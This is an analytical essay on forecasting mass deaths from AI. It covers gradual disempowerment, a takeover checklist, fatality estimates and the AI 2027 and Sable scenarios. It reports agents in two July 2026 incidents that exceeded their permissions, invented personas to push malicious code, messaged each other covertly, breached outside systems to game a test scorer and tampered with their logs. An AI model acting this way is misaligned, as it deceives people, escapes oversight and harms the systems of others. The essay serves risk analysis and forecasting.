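Most forecasting questions about AI ask whether an event will happen by a certain date. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study gave five risks, including inequality and unemployment, more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even after mitigations. But financial losses counted as catastrophic harm, and five years is probably too short for the changes Kulveit and colleagues describe to kill many people.

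A higher death threshold doesn't solve the problem if it also has a time limit. Suppose that economic decline caused 20 million extra deaths a year for 40 years. The total would be 800 million, about a tenth of humanity today. But at most 100 million people would die from it in any five-year period, far below the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a global catastrophe. Even a forecaster who was certain of this decline and its death toll should therefore answer that no such catastrophe will occur.

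It would also be hard to establish that AI was responsible. Doctors certified most deaths in Russia in the 1990s, yet researchers still disagree about the cause after decades of study. Trade, ageing and changes in government policy would affect death rates at the same time as job losses, and so would any medical advances that AI made possible.

Researchers could instead put separate questions about this route to two groups. For example, they could ask experts in public health and welfare policy how many extra deaths to expect over 20 years if a third of a country's workers lost their jobs and benefits replaced half their pay. Those experts could answer without knowing much about AI, and AI specialists could estimate how likely such job losses are.

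Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Those figures would help to detect whether people are losing power, but people could lose much of their power and stay healthy. To detect deaths, researchers could link employment records to death records, as Sullivan and von Wachter did, and check whether workers replaced by AI die at a higher rate where benefits are lower.

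## Killing by AI systems that have taken control

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power against people's wishes, whereas gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI system to seek power. Many of the highest death forecasts come from people who have a takeover in mind. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that takeover is the main reason he expects enormous numbers of deaths in the next decade.

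Such forecasts combine two probabilities:

P(mass deaths from takeover) = P(takeover) × P(mass deaths, given takeover)

One forecaster might give takeover a 10% chance and be certain that it would kill nearly everyone. Another might give it a 40% chance and think it would lead to mass deaths a quarter of the time. Both would report a 10% chance of mass deaths from takeover, despite disagreeing about how likely takeover is and what would follow. An AI agent breaking into a company's servers would be some evidence about takeover, but very little about what AI systems would do with eight billion people afterwards.

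### What AI systems would need to take control

A complete account of a takeover has to explain five things:

1. AI systems pursue aims that conflict with those of the people responsible for them.
2. They act on those aims, and nobody notices in time.
3. They gain resources, such as money and computing power.
4. They gain influence over the physical world, through machines or through people.
5. People try to shut them down and fail.

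MIRI argues at length that AI systems would have aims that conflict with ours. Developers don't write goals into a modern AI model. They adjust a huge network until its behaviour scores well, and MIRI expects this process to produce goals that only resemble the intended ones. It compares this to evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to good food and now leads them to junk food. The analogy is decent evidence that training can miss its target, but weaker evidence about how far it would miss, because evolution also left most parents caring a great deal about their children.

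MIRI's case for resistance to shutdown is instrumental convergence again: whatever a system's goal, it will probably fail if someone switches it off.

However, an AI system with conflicting aims might not attempt a takeover. It could lose everything if it failed, while a bargain with people might achieve some of its aims. If AI improves gradually, AI systems could spend a long time powerful enough to bargain but too weak to be sure of winning. Bargaining becomes less attractive to them as their advantage over people grows, so this objection is weaker if their abilities grow suddenly.

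### Two incidents in July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could hack into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most they could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 10 involved Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122 runs.

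In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. Some tasks were set up wrongly and seemed impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

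The model may have attacked because it thought the people were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Mistaken beliefs about the test therefore can't fully explain its behaviour.

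The other incident was much larger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately but found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack.

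The agents were trying to pass a test. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked and trick it. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they mistakenly believed the scorer would reject it, so the attack gained them nothing. Although they tried to tamper with the records of their actions, Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some agents refused to take part, and a few even tried to stop the others from copying private data.

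| Step | AISI's test | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting aims | Agents broke limits to finish a task | Agents broke limits to pass a test |
| Acting unnoticed | About three days | Weeks, although staff saw early signs in May |
| Resources | Fake accounts | Stolen logins, control of servers, pooled computing power |
| Influence over the physical world | None, and a maintainer saw through the deception | None |
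| Resistance to shutdown | None reported; AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert | None reported once OpenAI began stopping the runs |

OpenAI's security staff accidentally wiped the message board in early July while fixing another problem, and the agents had a new one by 8 July. The longest delay was in noticing the agents' involvement, since OpenAI didn't connect them with the attack until 20 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, and that the same models are over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT.

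Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher quoted by Platformer, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" by a route in which AI systems first take over the AI company. She worried that after another jump of the same size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, agents might try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside the company.

That concern is reasonable when it comes to acting unnoticed and gaining resources, and the breach is strong evidence for both. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test that would soon be over, whereas AI systems taking over the world would probably have to pursue an aim for months or years, including while people were trying to stop them. Neither group of agents controlled any machinery outside a data center, and nothing in their reported reasoning suggests they were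 trying to hurt anyone physically.

### Why AI systems in control might kill people

Even after taking control, AI systems would need a reason to kill people, or to do something that kills people as a side effect.

An AI system that has taken control might kill people because they could still threaten it. *But why would the AI kill us?* asks why an AI system would leave "clever antagonists" behind. Survivors could sabotage its power supply or build a rival AI. But it could prevent this by taking away their weapons and computer chips, so its motive to kill them is strongest when its control is too weak to do that reliably. An AI system that had only just won might therefore be more dangerous than one with overwhelming power.

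Many people could also die during an attempted takeover, even if it fails. AI systems might attack to weaken governments, using the kinds of weapons that earlier sections describe, or governments might fight back with their own. Suppose that over a decade, five rogue AI systems try to seize power and people defeat them all. Each attempt could still have killed millions, but an estimate of deaths "given takeover" would leave those deaths out.

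The third possibility is that AI systems kill people without caring whether they live or die, by building an industry that uses up the land, energy and materials people depend on. Its waste heat alone could do it. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If AI systems built nuclear or fusion plants that produced 600 times what people use today, they would add heat equal to a tenth of the absorbed sunlight. That would warm the planet by at least 6°C, and probably by much more, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. An industry that doubled in size every year would reach this point in a little over nine years. (Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they would compete with farms for land.)

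### Why they might spare people

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that keeping people alive would probably delay such an industry's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach in space. If he is right, even a very slight concern for people could be enough to save them, though perhaps only in shelters on a ruined planet.

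AI systems' concern for people might be left over from training, since developers try to instill it. It could also come from bargaining. Greenblatt mainly has in mind unusual partners, such as aliens the AI systems might meet one day, who could reward them for having kept humanity alive. He also includes "acausal trade", in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other would want because they can predict each other's choices. Ordinary deals with people matter less here because he wouldn't count it as a takeover if AI systems gained power through such deals and mostly kept their side.

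He lists several cases in which slight concern for people wouldn't be enough to protect them. An impatient AI system might consider even a month's delay a serious loss. If several AI systems were racing each other to expand, one that stopped to protect people might lose. Or a system might never act on such a low priority, as often happens in human organisations.

The argument that AI systems would spare people because doing so would take only a tiny share of their resources faces a more basic objection. A billionth of everything that AI systems could reach in space might still include a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. If an AI system valued the last galaxy as much as the first, a slight preference for keeping people alive wouldn't be enough to make it give up a galaxy. The argument works only if the system values additional resources less as it acquires more, or if it has some separate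 reason to protect people.

Slight concern for humans also does little to protect people during the takeover. An AI system that would accept a month's delay to save humanity might not accept a higher risk of the takeover failing.

### How many would die

Greenblatt guesses that, if AI systems take over, about 50% of the people alive will die on average and there is about a 25% chance of extinction. He builds up these figures from separate causes:

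| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AI systems that specifically aim to kill people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. Together, the causes give roughly a 25% chance that everyone dies. In the other 75% of cases, he expects 35% of people to die on average:

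25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

Greenblatt doesn't estimate the chance that a takeover would kill more than a million people, but this average sets a minimum for it. A takeover can't kill more than 100% of people, so the average can be 50% only if at least about half of takeovers kill more than a million. The true share could be much higher, because a takeover that killed 1% of humanity would add little to the average but would still kill 80 million people.

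Greenblatt expects most of the deaths within a few years of takeover, but he counts extinction if it happens at any time in the following 300 years. His definition of death also includes changing people's minds so drastically, without their consent, that they effectively become someone else.

Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying that 35% by Greenblatt's estimates gives an average loss of about 17% of humanity, or 1.4 billion people, and roughly a 9% chance of extinction. Both figures include deaths after 2036, since most of the killing after a takeover in 2035 might happen in the late 2030s, and extinction could take until the 2330s.

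Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but he gives a number for each step, so readers can substitute their own. He puts the chance that AI systems would have at least slight motivation to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that this wouldn't be enough at about 20%. On those estimates, people would be safe from industrial expansion in roughly 70% of takeovers. One commenter put the first chance at no more than 10% to 15%. With the midpoint of that range, 12.5%, people would be safe in only about 10% of takeovers.

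Other guesses also vary, and nobody has data on takeovers that could settle the question. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought the chance of a takeover killing billions was closer to 50% than to 99%, while another participant in the debate expects about 89% of people to die on average.

### Two stories of a takeover

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings. In both, an American company uses AI to speed up its own research, and researchers find evidence that one of its models has developed aims of its own. In the "Race" ending, a committee narrowly votes to keep using the model because China is close behind. The model designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the US and Chinese governments give their AI systems more and more authority, including special zones where robots build factories.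 In 2030, because people are in the way of further expansion, the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunt down the survivors with drones. In the other ending, the committee slows down, people keep control and there are no mass deaths.

In the story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI system called Sable secretly escapes from the company that made it. It gets money and human helpers, then causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment and labour. People provide more computing power and robots. Once Sable no longer needs people, it uses the Earth for its own purposes, and those who remain die as a result.

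| Element | *AI 2027*, "Race" ending | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting aims | Argued for, from how companies train models | Argued for in the rest of the book |
| Acting unnoticed | Researchers notice, but the committee carries on | Assumed |
| Resources | The company and governments provide them | Sable acquires them, then people provide more |
| Physical influence | Robot factories | Human helpers, then robots |
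| Failure to shut it down | Explained by rivalry with China and misplaced trust | Explained mainly by secrecy and dependence |
| Reason to kill | People obstruct expansion | The pandemic increases dependence; later deaths are a side effect |
| Failure of defences | Assumed, because the AI systems are far more capable | Assumed for the same reason |

Both stories explain how AI systems gain control much better than they explain why nothing limits the deaths. *AI 2027* comes with separate research to support its forecasts of AI progress, but it covers the killing in about a paragraph. It doesn't explain why nobody detects the disease in time or why no isolated group escapes both the disease and the drones. If the AI systems already run the laboratories, armies and communications, these omissions are less serious than in a story about terrorists. But then the story's plausibility depends almost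 entirely on whether people would give AI systems that much control.

The killing in *AI 2027* also conflicts with Greenblatt's argument that sparing people would take few resources. The AI systems scan their victims' brains and store copies, which suggests they place some value on people. Greenblatt would still count the victims as dead, since nobody asked for their consent. The story needs AI systems that value people enough to keep a record of them but not enough to tolerate them for slightly longer. That is possible, but *AI 2027* doesn't argue for it.

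In both stories, the AI systems don't kill everyone until they have robots to do the work. Shorter accounts tend to ignore the problem of how that work would get done.

### Power, chips and factories

Sceptics consider AI's dependence on human workers a serious problem for this scenario. RAND researchers found that to cause extinction, an AI system would need, among other things, to be able to operate without human maintainers. Today's AI runs on electricity from power stations run by people and on chips from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, each of which has around 100,000 parts. An AI system that killed the workers in this supply chain would eventually stop running.

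AI systems might keep running for a while without people to maintain them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Chip and memory faults occurred at a rate that would affect about 9% of the chips in a year. If every such fault destroyed a chip and nobody replaced any, half the chips would still be working after seven years. Electricity would probably fail long before that, because most power stations need regular deliveries of fuel and people to run and repair them.

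The usual reply is that robots will replace the workers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than the year before. At that growth rate, it would take 77 years to have one for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. It would take less than ten years if robots built more robots and the number doubled every year. AI systems would need far fewer robots if they only had to maintain their own supply chain, but those robots would have to be much more versatile than most of today's industrial robots, which repeat a few movements in a fixed place. The reply is therefore plausible for a later date, if robots become good at repairs, mining and construction as well as assembly.

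AI systems could also rely on people. Some might help for money, out of conviction or under threat, and others might not realise whom they were working for. In the early twentieth century, about a thousand senior officials, nearly all of them British, governed some 300 million people in India with the help of Indian clerks, police and soldiers. Rulers who depend on the people they rule can evidently stay in power for a long time. But Britain also had an army there, and in the only recent test of whether an AI agent could persuade someone to help it, AISI's maintainer refused to cooperate.

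AI systems that relied on human workers would have a reason to keep those workers alive, along with the farmers, doctors and others who support them. This reliance is a good argument against early extinction, and while it lasts, it makes deaths on the scale of a global catastrophe less likely. But it offers hardly any protection against a million deaths. The COVID-19 pandemic killed many times that number while power stations and chip factories kept running. AI systems that needed nearly all of humanity could still kill several million people to win a war, punish a country that resisted or frighten everyone else into working.
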